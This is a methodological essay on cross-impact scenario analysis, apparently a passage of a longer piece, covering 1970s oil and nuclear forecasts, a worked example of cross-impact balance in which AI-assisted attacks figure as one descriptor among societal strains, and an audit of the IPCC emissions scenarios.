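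| Reserves outside OPEC grow greatly before 1980 | yes | yes | no | yes, mainly in Mexico and the North Sea |
| A floor price protects energy investments | yes | yes | yes | in name only |
| Offshore activity grows strongly | yes | yes | no | yes, with a slump after 1986 |

The reference scenario and the "American" one both look accurate here. Which was more accurate depends on whether OPEC "stayed united", a phrase the experts never had to define. To avoid such vagueness, Mitchell and Tydeman required statements like "costs will rise by more than 20% in real terms" instead of "costs will rise significantly", and Schindler adopted this rule for his own trial. Of SEMA's six hypotheses, only the one about the floor price follows it.

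It is also unclear how much of the ranking came from interactions. Suppose, for illustration, that the experts gave each of the six hypotheses a 70% chance and thought none affected any other. The combination in which all six come true would still rank first, with a probability of about 12%, compared with about 5% for each combination in which exactly five do. SMIC's tie-breaking rule also raised the top scenario's probability. Many sets of scenario probabilities fit the answers equally well, and SEMA chose the one that gave the top scenario the highest probability, on the grounds that most experts have a favourite future in mind when they answer.

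SEMA misjudged the timing of the oil price rise. It split the period at 1980, partly because it believed OPEC planned to hold the real price steady until then and raise it steeply afterwards. Instead the price more than doubled in 1979 and 1980, after the Iranian revolution, and then fell for most of the 1980s. None of the six hypotheses covers an upheaval in a large producing country. A different panel might not have done better, since Schindler cites reports that Iran's rapid collapse surprised the entire US intelligence community.

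The floor price row is the most relevant to a search for dangerous combinations. All three scenarios assume a minimum price high enough to make energy investments profitable. The industrial countries agreed on a floor of $7 a barrel in 1976, but it was far too low to protect anyone. In 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped limiting its output to support the price, and within months oil fell from about $30 a barrel to about $10. Oil companies cancelled projects and laid up rigs. For SEMA's clients, the harmful combination was a divided OPEC with no effective floor. In the scenario in which OPEC broke up, offshore activity stayed very high because economic growth pushed up demand for energy.

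Half of the 64 combinations had no floor price, so the method did include the dangerous ones, but SEMA dropped them when it chose scenarios by probability. An analyst looking for outcomes that could ruin a client has to read further down the list of combinations ranked by probability, or rank them by harm as well as likelihood.

### Nobody kept score

The 1979 review held by the US Defense Technical Information Center is the master's thesis of Schindler, a navy lieutenant who was looking for a tool to help officials in a crisis. Under "demonstrated applications" he cites the CIA's work and studies of transport, population trends and energy. He presents these only as evidence that the method had been used. He found the claims made for the method plausible, but thought a final judgement had to wait for data from experiments or real applications.

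He then proposed fourteen criteria for choosing among the versions. They cover whether the events span the subject, whether judges can understand the questions and rate events by importance, whether the answers are consistent, whether the formula is justified, and how the version generates scenarios. The last four are counts of the estimates and calculations, included because he had to do the sums by hand. None of the criteria concerns whether forecasts come true, which makes sense for someone choosing a tool to demonstrate in a few months. His demonstration used an invented crisis in South Asia, so there was no outcome to check.

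Schindler cites a study which found that the simulated probabilities settle after about 50 plays, far fewer than the 1,000 that Gordon and Hayward ran. The simulation therefore gives consistent results for a given matrix, whether or not the estimates in the matrix are good. According to the same study, a shift in probability can be statistically significant and still make no difference to policy.

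Battelle, an American research organisation that got the technique from Enzer in the 1970s, probably made the most forecasts with it. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, says that Battelle's software supported well over 100 projects for companies and governments. Each project used up to 24 descriptors with two to four states, and the program ranked the resulting scenarios by how often they came up. Millett, who ran many of the projects himself, argues that probabilities improve scenarios, but he cites no case in which anyone compared a ranking with what later happened.

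With that many projects, comparing the forecasts with what happened would be informative. Suppose the top scenario in each of 100 projects had a 25% probability. If the figures were sound and the projects independent, about 25 of those scenarios should have happened, and a count of ten would be very unlikely by chance. A single project can't show whether the figures were sound, because a scenario with a 25% probability usually doesn't happen. The comparison would also need the original probabilities. Millett recommends revising them as news arrives, right up to the target date, which is sensible for a client but leaves little to predict by the final version.

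Researchers have checked other kinds of forecast against events. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) set out to do this for at least 400 forecasts and compare their methods. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that only two of nine attributes, method and time horizon, significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Cross-impact analysis is hard to class as either quantitative or qualitative because it makes calculations from qualitative judgements. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* summarises a review that found robust evidence for human judgement forecasting and quantitative prediction, but little for foresight methods, which include scenario work. It adds that the foresight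 field has shown little interest in evaluating itself.

The missing record of how these forecasts turned out doesn't show that they were bad. Clients paid for most of the studies, SEMA's list of projects withholds one client's name, and by 1990 few people had a reason to reopen a study from 1975. But consultancies advertise their successes, and a firm with a hundred projects and an excellent record would have had every reason to publish it. The lack of a published record is therefore slight evidence against spectacular success, and almost no evidence about whether the method beats asking the same experts directly. The best available evidence on that question is still Wright, Saunders and Ayton's small experiment with students, in which forecasts calculated from separate judgements were no better calibrated than direct ones.

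### The defence that the method teaches

Many practitioners would call this the wrong test, because they value the method for what people learn while filling in the matrix. Schindler argues that judges have to spell out how they think events are linked, and then notice where they disagree. Heuer found that the most useful techniques trace the logical consequences of analysts' judgements and make analysts state their assumptions. SEMA offered a seminar in which participants spent three days filling in a matrix and returned a fortnight later for half a day to discuss the results. It considered their arguments over cause and effect a benefit in themselves. Godet (2010), who co-developed SMIC-74, writes that the French school is less interested in possible futures than in desirable ones. He also admits that futurists have overused scenarios, and accepts part of the blame.

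This is a reasonable aim for a method, but if the probabilities are only a prompt for discussion, the ranking of scenarios has no authority. Yet SEMA used the ranking both to pick its scenarios and to decide which actions clients should put first. Millett is more consistent, since he is willing to call scenarios forecasts.

Researchers could also test the claim about learning by assigning teams at random, giving them all the same briefing and the same hours, and having half fill in a matrix while the other half only talk. Afterwards everyone would forecast events due within a year, and outside judges who didn't know which teams had used a matrix would rate the consequences each team had identified. An easier test is to ask people before the session which links they think matter most. If nobody listed the links that end up driving the result, the participants learned something from the matrix.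 Heuer's division already had some of what such a study needs, since it tested analysts' probability judgements in a half-day session and gave them feedback. He reports that, across the division's unconventional projects, analysts who began sceptical or hostile typically ended up calling the work interesting and well worth doing. This is weak evidence of learning, since people say the same about many enjoyable workshops.

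The European Environment Agency reviewed the evidence for scenarios in general and found little compelling support for the large claims made about them, though the limited research suggests gains in decision-making and individual learning. Millett claims more specifically that probabilities make executives look at likely futures they would rather ignore. The offshore study counts against this claim, because its reference scenario was the one in which every development favored the industry.

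In the Institute for the Future's *Foresight Forensics*, a forecaster compares some old scenarios with what happened and finds that the pessimistic parts were the most accurate, while the parts that needed institutions to cooperate were the least accurate. From this comparison, the forecaster recognises a recurring habit of wanting to believe in institutions.

### An early warning about reactors

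Shell's planners, who usually get the credit for preparing the company for the 1973 oil shock, produced the decade's best-known warning without using a cross-impact matrix. According to a colleague, their leader, Pierre Wack, called probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

The strongest candidate from the cross-impact family is a 1972 study of French nuclear energy, which SEMA describes in the same brochure. A working group listed 51 variables and, for each ordered pair, entered 1 in a matrix if a change in the first would directly change the second, and 0 if not. The sum of each row shows how many other variables that row's variable directly affects. The program then multiplies the matrix by itself to count two-step chains. If an accident affects public opinion and public opinion affects where a utility can build, the new matrix links the accident to building sites, even though nobody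 entered that link. Further multiplications count longer chains, and the ranking of the variables usually stops changing by the eighth or ninth power.

| Variable | Rank by direct influence | Rank with chains included |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to outside effects, including public reaction | 5 | 1 |
| Finding sites for power stations | 32 | 10 |
| An accidental nuclear catastrophe | 26 | 15 |
| A revolutionary invention | 10 | 29 |

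SEMA says this alerted it to the importance of public opinion three years before the French debate intensified and slowed the building programme. Later events mostly fit the table. Austrians voted in 1978 not to start up a finished reactor, France abandoned a site at Plogoff in Brittany in 1981 after years of protest, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 turned voters against nuclear power in Italy, a thousand kilometres away. No revolutionary reactor displaced the existing designs. But France kept building reactors, and by 1990 they supplied about three-quarters of its electricity.

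The two middle rows are interesting because the group had not rated either variable highly. However, public reaction already stood fifth before the calculation, and SEMA calls the fear of the atom well known and traces it to Hiroshima. The group judged the interactions and could answer 0 for any pair. But a 1 records only that an influence exists, not whether it raises or lowers the other variable, so the program can't distinguish protest that makes accidents less likely from protest that makes them more likely. The program ranks single variables, and people inferred the combination of an accident and a frightened public from that ranking. SEMA also chose the example years later, for a brochure meant to win clients, and did not mention any variables that rose in the ranking and then turned out not to matter.

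## A small worked example with AI failures and social strains

Experts who gave probabilities in the 1970s often contradicted themselves, and analysts disagreed about how to correct their estimates. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, avoided this problem with cross-impact balance (CIB), a method that doesn't use probabilities. Weimer-Jehle developed it in 2001, during a project on the liberalised electricity market, and published a full description in 2006. Without probabilities, CIB can't rank a probable disaster above an improbable one. It is used mainly in energy, climate and sustainability research, according to the *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre where the method was developed.

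### The procedure

A descriptor's states must be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. An expert scores each state's influence on every state of every other descriptor, from −3 (strongly hinders) through 0 (no influence) to +3 (strongly promotes). For example, a high petrol price might score +2 for "cycling is common" and −2 for "cycling is rare". Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, recommends scores that add up to zero in this way, because promoting one state also hinders the alternatives.

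To check a scenario, the analyst marks the row of each state in it and adds up the marked rows, column by column. The sum in a column is the total push that this state receives from the rest of the scenario. The scenario is consistent if, for every descriptor, no other state has a higher sum than the chosen one. In symbols,

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) for every descriptor j and every state l of j,

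where zᵢ is the state of descriptor i in the scenario and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the score for the push of i's state k on j's state l. A tie doesn't make a scenario inconsistent. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains that the software for the method, ScenarioWizard, tests every possible combination of states.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates the rule with five acquaintances who can each agree with a statement, disagree with it or be indifferent. They influence one another to different degrees, and Ray likes to take the opposite view to Max. Only two of the 243 (3⁵) possible scenarios are consistent, one in which everyone is indifferent and one in which Nancy and Max agree with the statement and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although the matrix contains no direct influence between them, because Ray influences Helen and Helen strongly influences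 Tom.

Analysts can also start from an inconsistent scenario. They move every descriptor that is out of place to the state with the highest sum. This may put other descriptors out of place, so they add up the columns again and repeat. In the example of the five acquaintances, one starting scenario takes five rounds to reach a consistent one. Because the number of scenarios is finite and each has only one successor, every start eventually reaches either a consistent scenario, which no longer changes, or a cycle, which is a loop of scenarios that repeats forever. The basin of a consistent scenario or cycle contains all the starting scenarios that end there, including its own members.

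Gordon's two answers about plastics and regulation contradict each other as conditional probabilities, and together they form a cycle. Suppose that growth in plastics encourages regulation and a lack of growth discourages it, while regulation discourages growth and a lack of regulation encourages it. Then growth brings regulation, regulation stops the growth, the rules lapse, and growth resumes. CIB accepts both judgements as they stand, but none of the four scenarios is consistent, which is awkward for an analyst who needs a list of scenarios.

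### Four descriptors with equal pushes

This example is invented, with scores chosen for easy arithmetic. It has four descriptors, each with a good and a bad state: AI-assisted attacks (contained or frequent), trust in public information (adequate or low), entry-level employment (steady or falling) and government capacity (adequate or overloaded).

Every good state pushes the other three descriptors towards good by 1, and every bad state pushes them towards bad by 1. It is easy to think of reasons. Frequent attacks take up officials' time, people who distrust official warnings fall for more fraud, young people without work are easier to recruit into it, and an overloaded government neglects training schemes. The full matrix looks like this:

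| From / to | Attacks contained | Attacks frequent | Trust adequate | Trust low | Jobs steady | Jobs falling | Government adequate | Government overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | | | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Attacks frequent | | | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Trust adequate | +1 | −1 | | | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Trust low | −1 | +1 | | | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
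| Jobs steady | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Jobs falling | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | | −1 | +1 |
| Government adequate | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Government overloaded | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |

In the scenario with frequent attacks, low trust, steady jobs and an adequate government, each of the four descriptors is in a state that the other three push it away from. "Attacks contained" receives −1 from low trust, +1 from steady jobs and +1 from the adequate government, for a total of +1, and "attacks frequent" receives the opposite, −1. The other descriptors therefore push attacks back towards contained, and they push trust back towards adequate for the same reason. "Jobs steady" receives −1 from the frequent attacks, −1 from low trust and +1 from the adequate government, for a total of −1, so employment should start to fall. The government should also become overloaded.

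With equal pushes, each descriptor simply follows the majority of the other three. Of the 16 scenarios, only the one in which everything is good and the one in which everything is bad are consistent. The other 14 behave according to the number of failures:

- From one failure (four scenarios), the system recovers in a single round. The three good descriptors outvote the bad one, and each of them still has two good neighbours.
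- From three failures (four scenarios), the last good descriptor follows the others into its bad state.
- From two failures (six scenarios), the system never settles. Each bad descriptor has two good neighbours and recovers, while each good one has two bad neighbours and fails. In the next round, they all swap back.

The basins of all-good and all-bad therefore contain five scenarios each, and the other six scenarios alternate indefinitely in three pairs. In this invented example, frequent attacks are a moderate AI failure in the strict sense, since the other three descriptors absorb them when they are the only problem.

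Finding all-bad on the list is less informative than it looks, because all-bad must be consistent whenever all-good is. Every bad state in this matrix has exactly the opposite effect of the corresponding good state, and Weimer-Jehle proves that in such a matrix the mirror image of every consistent scenario is also consistent. Experts can easily produce a matrix like this without meaning to, because anyone who has just scored low trust at −2 will tend to score adequate trust at +2. Lists of only two opposite scenarios are also a known difficulty, and *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) has a section on these "bipolar" results in its chapter on problems in practice.

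### A heavier push from an overloaded government

We now change one row so that an overloaded government pushes each of the other three descriptors towards bad by 2 instead of 1. This might be the case if, in Bales's terms, society's capacity to respond affects every other harm. An adequate government still pushes them towards good by 1. If a descriptor's two states tie, it keeps its current state.

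All-good and all-bad are still the only consistent scenarios. But the scenario with frequent attacks and low trust, which used to alternate, now goes like this:

| Round | Attacks | Trust | Jobs | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | frequent | low | steady | adequate |
| 1 | contained | adequate | falling | overloaded |
| 2 | frequent | low | falling | adequate |
| 3 | frequent | low | falling | overloaded |

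The change affects the result in round 2. Contained attacks and adequate trust together push jobs towards steady by 2, but the overloaded government pushes them towards falling by 2, and the tie leaves them falling. With equal pushes, jobs would have recovered in this round. Attacks, trust and jobs are all bad when round 2 ends, and the government is overwhelmed in round 3.

The same happens from every start with two failures:

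| Starting scenarios | How many | Equal pushes | Overloaded government pushes by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 1 | all-good | all-good |
| One failure | 4 | all-good | all-good |
| Two failures | 6 | alternate for ever | all-bad |
| Three failures | 4 | all-bad | all-bad |
| Four failures | 1 | all-bad | all-bad |

The basin of all-bad grows from five scenarios to eleven, while the basin of all-good stays at five. The system still recovers from any single failure, including an overloaded government. But any two failures now cause the other two, so leaving all-bad takes at least three repairs. After only two, the remaining two failures would undo them. This difference between the number of failures that leads to all-bad and the number of repairs needed to leave it was not an input, but a result of the combined impacts.

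The list of consistent scenarios is the same in both versions. The usual measure of how consistent a scenario is doesn't distinguish the versions either. Weimer-Jehle defines it as the smallest lead that any chosen state has over its best rival. That lead is 6 for both consistent scenarios (+3 against −3), and it stays 6 after the change because the pressure on the government does not increase. The total of the chosen states' sums rises from 12 to 15 for the all-bad scenario, but it doesn't measure how many starts lead there.

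Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026), in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, also object that the standard method only lists the scenarios in which a system can settle. They use mathematics from input-output economics, which traces how a change in one industry spreads to its suppliers, to estimate how much sustained outside effort would move a system from one consistent scenario to another. In the example, their measure would miss the change too, at least for the move that matters, from all-good to all-bad. It takes its scores from the states in the starting scenario, and nothing in the all-good scenario is overloaded, so the estimated effort is the same in both versions.

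Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, found a bad resting point of this kind in a real application. Their model of population and development had three descriptors and moved between scenarios with fixed probabilities. In it, low-income countries were more likely to stay stuck in a demographic trap when economic development didn't get priority alongside education. They compared this result with a review of demographic research, which few users of cross-impact methods have done. They also found that modelling the moves as random gives more information about the routes between scenarios but may lose information about where those routes end.

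### How far to trust the count

The figure of eleven depends on several choices unrelated to AI or governments, including the tie rule. If ties went to the good state instead, jobs would recover in round 2 of the table above, the six scenarios with two failures would alternate again, and the all-bad basin would shrink back to five. If ties went to the bad state, the basin would have twelve members, because an overloaded government would be enough on its own to lead to all-bad.

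The size of the overloaded government's score matters just as much. At 1.5, its influence is too weak to change anything, and the all-bad basin stays at five members. At 3, there are no ties, and the basin has twelve members under any tie rule. The result therefore depends on whether this influence is less or more than twice as strong as the others. An expert who writes 2 instead of 1 rarely means "exactly twice". As Ross and colleagues point out, the scores only rank influences by strength, but CIB adds them up as if the steps between them were equal.

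Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying the whole matrix by a positive number leaves the results unchanged, so it doesn't matter if one panel's scores are all three times another's. The same is true of multiplying all the scores in one descriptor's columns. An expert can therefore overrate how sensitive public trust is to everything else without affecting the results, as long as the overrating is by the same factor throughout. But overrating how much public trust affects everything else can change both the consistent scenarios and the basins.

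The analyst also chooses the order in which descriptors update. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules, which all give the same consistent scenarios but can give different basins and cycles. The usual rule moves all misplaced descriptors at once. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, moves only one per step, the one furthest out of place. In the version with equal pushes, a start with two failures leaves all four descriptors equally far out of place, so the outcome depends on which one the analyst moves first. If a failed descriptor recovers first, only one failure remains and it recovers too. If a good one fails first, all four end up failing. Another of Weimer-Jehle's rules is meant for systems whose descriptors react at different speeds. The analyst lists the descriptors from fastest to slowest and always moves the first misplaced one. If attacks come first on the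 list, a start with frequent attacks and one other failure ends well, because the attacks recover first, but a start with contained attacks and two other failures ends badly.

The endless alternation therefore comes from moving all the descriptors at once. Weimer-Jehle proves that if every pair of states push each other equally hard, as in the version with equal pushes, the matrix can't have a cycle when only one descriptor moves at a time.

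The heavier push still matters when one descriptor moves at a time, though its effect is smaller. If the government is overloaded and one other descriptor has failed, the two remaining good descriptors are further out of place than the government, so they fail before it can recover. The three scenarios of this kind, which could have gone either way, now always end in all-bad. The three with two failures and an adequate government remain undecided. The all-bad basin therefore grows from five scenarios, with six undecided, to eight, with three undecided. It grows under both rules, but the figure of eleven doesn't hold under this one.

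Some users also treat the size of a basin as a measure of probability. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, suggests filling in a matrix for each period, choosing the consistent scenario with the largest basin each time, and treating the resulting chain as the system's most probable path. Zhao notes that if a matrix treats good and bad alike, the extreme good and extreme bad scenarios have equal basins, so the chain might jump from one to the other in adjacent periods. Manual weights or an expert vote would break the tie, but the forecast would then depend on those weights or votes. The size of a basin is also a count of starting points, which gives a probability only if all of them are equally likely. A country with contained attacks, adequate trust, steady jobs and a functioning government isn't equally likely to be in any of the 16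 scenarios tomorrow.

The rounds also don't correspond to months or years. To attach the calculation to a calendar, Ross and colleagues suggest asking the panel for one date, roughly when the fastest descriptor would respond to a shock, but they stress that this would be another judgement, not a measurement. Ross calls stepping a matrix through time "structured expert judgement", useful for exploration and stress-testing, and warns against treating the resulting pathways as projections. The example supports only the modest conclusion that if an overloaded government harms everything else substantially more than the other failures do, fewer pairs of failures are survivable, and an analyst should look at the pairs.

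### Two failures that are harmless apart

The collapse in the example results from several small pushes, but other combinations can be dangerous even when neither factor pushes toward collapse on its own. Suppose frequent attacks alone don't overload the government, because people follow official advice, install the fixes and ignore forged messages. Suppose low trust alone doesn't either, because nobody needs the advice in quiet times. When both happen, people ignore the advice during the attacks, every incident lasts longer, and the government is overwhelmed.

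A judge filling in the matrix considers one influence at a time. When asked whether frequent attacks push the government towards being overloaded, the judge pictures a country much like the present one, with adequate trust, and answers 0. When asked the same about low trust, the judge pictures a year with few attacks and again answers 0. Both answers are right, but the calculation adds them, so frequent attacks and low trust together also score 0.

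If the analysis has only these three descriptors and everything else is 0 as well, "adequate" and "overloaded" always tie, and all eight scenarios are consistent. One of them is a country with frequent attacks, low trust and a government that is coping well, a scenario the analyst ought to rule out. Under the rule that ties change nothing, a government that starts adequate stays adequate.

The standard reply is to add a descriptor called "both have failed", with the states "no" and "yes". Weimer-Jehle's 2009 paper contains a small matrix that does the job. Each good state pushes the new descriptor towards "no" by 2, and each bad state pushes it towards "yes" by 1:

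| Attacks | Trust | Sum for "no" | Sum for "yes" | Both have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contained | adequate | +4 | −4 | no |
| frequent | adequate | +1 | −1 | no |
| contained | low | +1 | −1 | no |
| frequent | low | −2 | +2 | yes |

One working safeguard outweighs one failure, so the answer becomes "yes" only when both safeguards have failed. The analyst then scores "yes" as pushing the government towards overloaded by 2 and "no" as pushing it towards adequate by 2. The four descriptors now have 16 combinations. Four are consistent, one for each combination of attacks and trust, and the government is overloaded only in the one where both safeguards have failed. The judge's two zeros remain in the matrix and are still correct.

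The recipe extends to larger groups. For the hospital with mains power, a generator and batteries, each working supply would push the new descriptor, "all power lost", towards "no" by 3, and each failed one would push it towards "yes" by 1. With two failures, "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 3, so the descriptor switches to "yes" only when all three supplies fail.

### What a matrix of pairs can represent

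More generally, Weimer-Jehle proves that for any problem with a finite number of states whose answer consists of resting points, cycles and the routes into them, at least one CIB matrix gives exactly that answer. The proof uses the matrix above, which computes the logical AND, and a second one for NOT. Any logical rule can be built from these two, so CIB can in principle do whatever a universal computer can, and using only pairs and sums does not limit what it can express.

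It does cost extra descriptors, as Weimer-Jehle acknowledges, because there is no guarantee that a problem with a certain number of descriptors fits into a matrix of the same size. Sometimes it does. If attacks and trust were the only influences on the government, an analyst could skip the new descriptor and write the scores of 2 and 1 straight into the government's columns. But suppose that there are two dangerous pairs. Attacks with low trust overload the government, and so do job losses with heavy public debt, while attacks with job losses don't, and neither does low trust with heavy debt. Let R be the government's resistance when nothing has failed, and let A, T, J and D be the amounts by which the four failures wear it down. The analyst needs

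A + T > R and J + D > R, so A + T + J + D > 2R,

A + J < R and T + D < R, so A + T + J + D < 2R.

No numbers satisfy both lines, so direct scores cannot represent this, even if the judges know everything about the four pairs. Adding a "both have failed" descriptor for each dangerous pair solves the problem.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable matrix exists, and somebody still has to write it down. An analyst adds a "both have failed" descriptor for attacks and trust because somebody already suspects that attacks and distrust are worse together. The calculation can then show what else the overloaded government brings down, but it hasn't found the combination. Adding a descriptor for every combination in advance isn't practical either. Ten descriptors with one bad state each have 45 pairs of failures and 120 triples, and each added descriptor needs its own row and column of judgements.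 Weimer-Jehle's textbook lists context-dependent influences among the limitations of CIB, and says that the method studies people's mental models, not reality.

With little extra effort, analysts could improve their chances of finding the missing descriptor by asking, after each 0, whether any other state on the list would change the answer. A judge who replies "only if people had stopped believing official warnings" has supplied it. If nobody on the panel thinks of this, the 0 stays in the matrix and looks the same as a 0 for two unrelated developments.

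## The climate futures the IPCC had under-represented

A cross-impact analysis can leave out a danger because nobody listed the right descriptor, but people who write scenarios without a matrix miss things too. The best-documented claim that cross-impact analysis exposed such a gap comes from climate research. Vanessa Schweizer, who later co-wrote the study of demographic traps, used CIB to audit a set of scenarios that climate scientists worldwide were already using.

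### How the IPCC wrote its storylines

Climate models need figures for future greenhouse gas emissions, which depend on population, wealth, technology and politics. Nobody can forecast all of these to 2100, so the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments, has published sets of alternative emissions scenarios for modellers to share. Critics objected that its 1992 set disagreed with other published work on energy and carbon in major regions. In 1997 the IPCC began work on a new set, which it published in 2000 as the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES).

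More than 50 people from 18 countries wrote it, according to the IPCC. They reviewed the literature, identified the driving forces and main uncertainties, and wrote four *storylines*, short narratives about a world's population, economy, technology, environment and policy. Six modelling teams turned the narratives into 40 numerical scenarios. The writers posted drafts on a public website for comment.

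| Storyline | Outlook | Priority | Energy variants in the final summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | global | economic development | three: fossil-intensive, balanced, mostly non-fossil |
| A2 | regional | economic development | one |
| B1 | global | environment | one |
| B2 | regional | environment | one |

The IPCC admitted that this two-way division was very simplistic, since the storylines differ in many more than two respects. The writers settled the others by discussing which features seemed to go together. Only A1 got separate carbon-heavy and low-carbon versions. The IPCC explains that the team considered similar variations for the other storylines but pursued them only to a limited degree, to keep the number of scenarios down.

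Politics also shaped the set of scenarios. When government delegates met in Kathmandu in March 2000 to approve the summary, they raised the number of recommended scenarios from four to six and merged two carbon-heavy versions of A1, one based on coal and the other on unconventional oil and gas, into a single group called A1FI. The summary presented all 40 scenarios as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence".

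### The audit

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) tested that claim of equal validity in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*. They described the storylines as combinations of states and scored how the states influence one another. Then they checked the storylines and a very large number of other combinations for consistency, and ranked them all.

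CIB users rank scenarios by inconsistency score, which is the largest gap for any descriptor in the scenario. Suppose a scenario has low carbon intensity, meaning little carbon dioxide per unit of energy. If the other descriptors push towards "low" by 2 and towards "high" by 5, the gap for carbon intensity is 3. If no other descriptor has a larger gap, the scenario's inconsistency score is 3. A perfectly consistent scenario scores 0.

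Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* explains that some of the IPCC's scenarios described self-reinforcing trends that could last, while others described a world in transition. Schweizer concluded that the scenarios were not equally plausible as accounts of the long term.

The result people cite is that futures with very carbon-intensive energy were perfectly consistent, and stayed highly consistent when Schweizer changed the judgements. Their emissions might exceed those of any scenario in the SRES. Schweizer and Kriegler say the IPCC's set contained too few futures of this type.

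The SRES did include some of these futures. A1FI was in the set, and the modellers had also tried higher-emission variants of B2, the regional and environmentally minded storyline. In one of these, oil nearly runs out, transport depends on synthetic fuels, and emissions reach 23 billion tonnes of carbon a year by 2100, according to the IPCC. That is more than twice what the world emits now. But those variants appeared only in the technical chapters, and most users worked from the summary.

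The share of carbon-heavy futures in a list also depends on how the analyst divides the states. If coal and unconventional oil count as two states, the same judgements can produce about twice as many consistent carbon-heavy scenarios as they would with a single "fossil-intensive" state. The delegates in Kathmandu made the same kind of choice when they merged two groups. The finding that carbon-heavy futures survived changes in the judgements is therefore more informative than the number of such futures.

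Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to a real surprise. The calculation built the carbon-heavy combinations from influences scored one pair at a time, and the results could be compared with an independent record of what a large team of specialists had thought worth including. None of the studies from the 1970s had such a record.

### Emissions since 2000

At first, events seemed to support the audit. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 25 billion tonnes in 2000 to about 33 billion in 2010, or nearly 3% a year. Coal use rose from under 5 billion tonnes in 2000 to about 8 billion in 2013, largely because of China. Schweizer wrote that emissions had recently been observed tracking the highest rates the IPCC had considered, as the CIB study had anticipated.

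It is generous to say that the matrix anticipated those observations. The papers Schweizer cites for them came out between 2006 and 2008, and the doctoral thesis containing the audit dates from 2010, so anyone scoring influences in those years could have known that coal was booming. To count as a forecast, the matrix would have had to exist before the boom.

After 2010 the growth in emissions slowed to less than 1% a year. Coal use levelled off for most of a decade and then climbed to new records of nearly 9 billion tonnes, but growth stayed far below the earlier surge. The IPCC's successors to the SRES included RCP8.5, a pathway with emissions in roughly the same range as A1FI. The 8.5 is the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5 would warm the world by nearly 5°C, and researchers used it in a huge number of studies of climate damage.

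In spring 2026 the scientists designing the next set of scenarios wrote that emissions as high as those of RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, "have become implausible". According to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* (2026), their reasons are the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions. In the highest of the new scenarios, governments roll back clean energy policy and the world warms by about 3.5°C.

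Some critics think even the remaining high scenarios go too far. Roger Pielke Jr., in AEI's *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, objects to SSP3-7.0, which assumes nearly 13 billion people and a five-fold increase in coal use by 2100. He considers neither remotely plausible. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that long-range models project a return to coal because of systematic errors in outlooks for fossil fuel production.

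Others defend the high scenarios as stress tests. Three climate scientists quoted in Eos say that RCP8.5 was always a worst case, not a likely outcome. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, adds that lower emissions can cause the same damage if the climate is more sensitive than expected or if warming soils and oceans absorb less carbon. This second argument supports using high scenarios in ice-sheet research, but it doesn't address the audit, which was about societies and their energy.

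The following decade supported the audit if it is read as a claim that the IPCC in 2000 gave too little space to carbon-heavy development, but the evidence now contradicts it if it is read as a claim that such development would sustain itself for a century. Another of Schweizer's results looks better in hindsight. A1T, the version of A1 that mostly leaves fossil fuels behind, became much more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the assumed influence of globally minded environmental policy on clean energy. Policy and cheap clean technology are the main reasons why the worst emissions path now looks implausible. The matrix was therefore sensitive to a judgement that proved important, but few people quoted that result.

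### Why a consistent future need not be a likely one

People in Sweden drove on the left until 1967, when the government moved everyone to the right overnight. Both arrangements are consistent, since each driver has every reason to do what the others do. A CIB analysis of British roads would also list both, with equal scores. But the chance that Britain will switch in the next ten years is close to zero, because it already drives on the left and nothing is pushing it to change.

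Besides its consistency, the probability of a combination also depends on where the world starts and on forces that are not in the matrix. For example, solar panels became roughly 90% cheaper during the 2010s. If a matrix from 2010 has no descriptor for their price, or scores the price's influence as people understood it then, the coal-powered future stays consistent in that matrix unless somebody edits it.

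It is as easy to make the reverse error and assume that an inconsistent scenario is unlikely, when it can be very likely, at least for a while. In 2024 the world set records for both new solar capacity and coal consumption. Judges would probably say that each development works against the other, so the calculation would discard the combination or rank it low, even though it happened. Periods of inconsistency, which Schweizer calls transitions, can last for decades, longer than most governments plan for. Anyone worried about disasters has particular reason to care about these periods, and in nuclear waste research critics have charged that CIB understates risk.

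A scenario can be internally consistent and still misstate conditions in 2020, so climate modellers check for this separately. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) flags scenarios whose coal production doesn't match the historical figures. The check is crude and reveals little about 2100, but it compares a scenario with evidence that doesn't depend on its writers' judgment.

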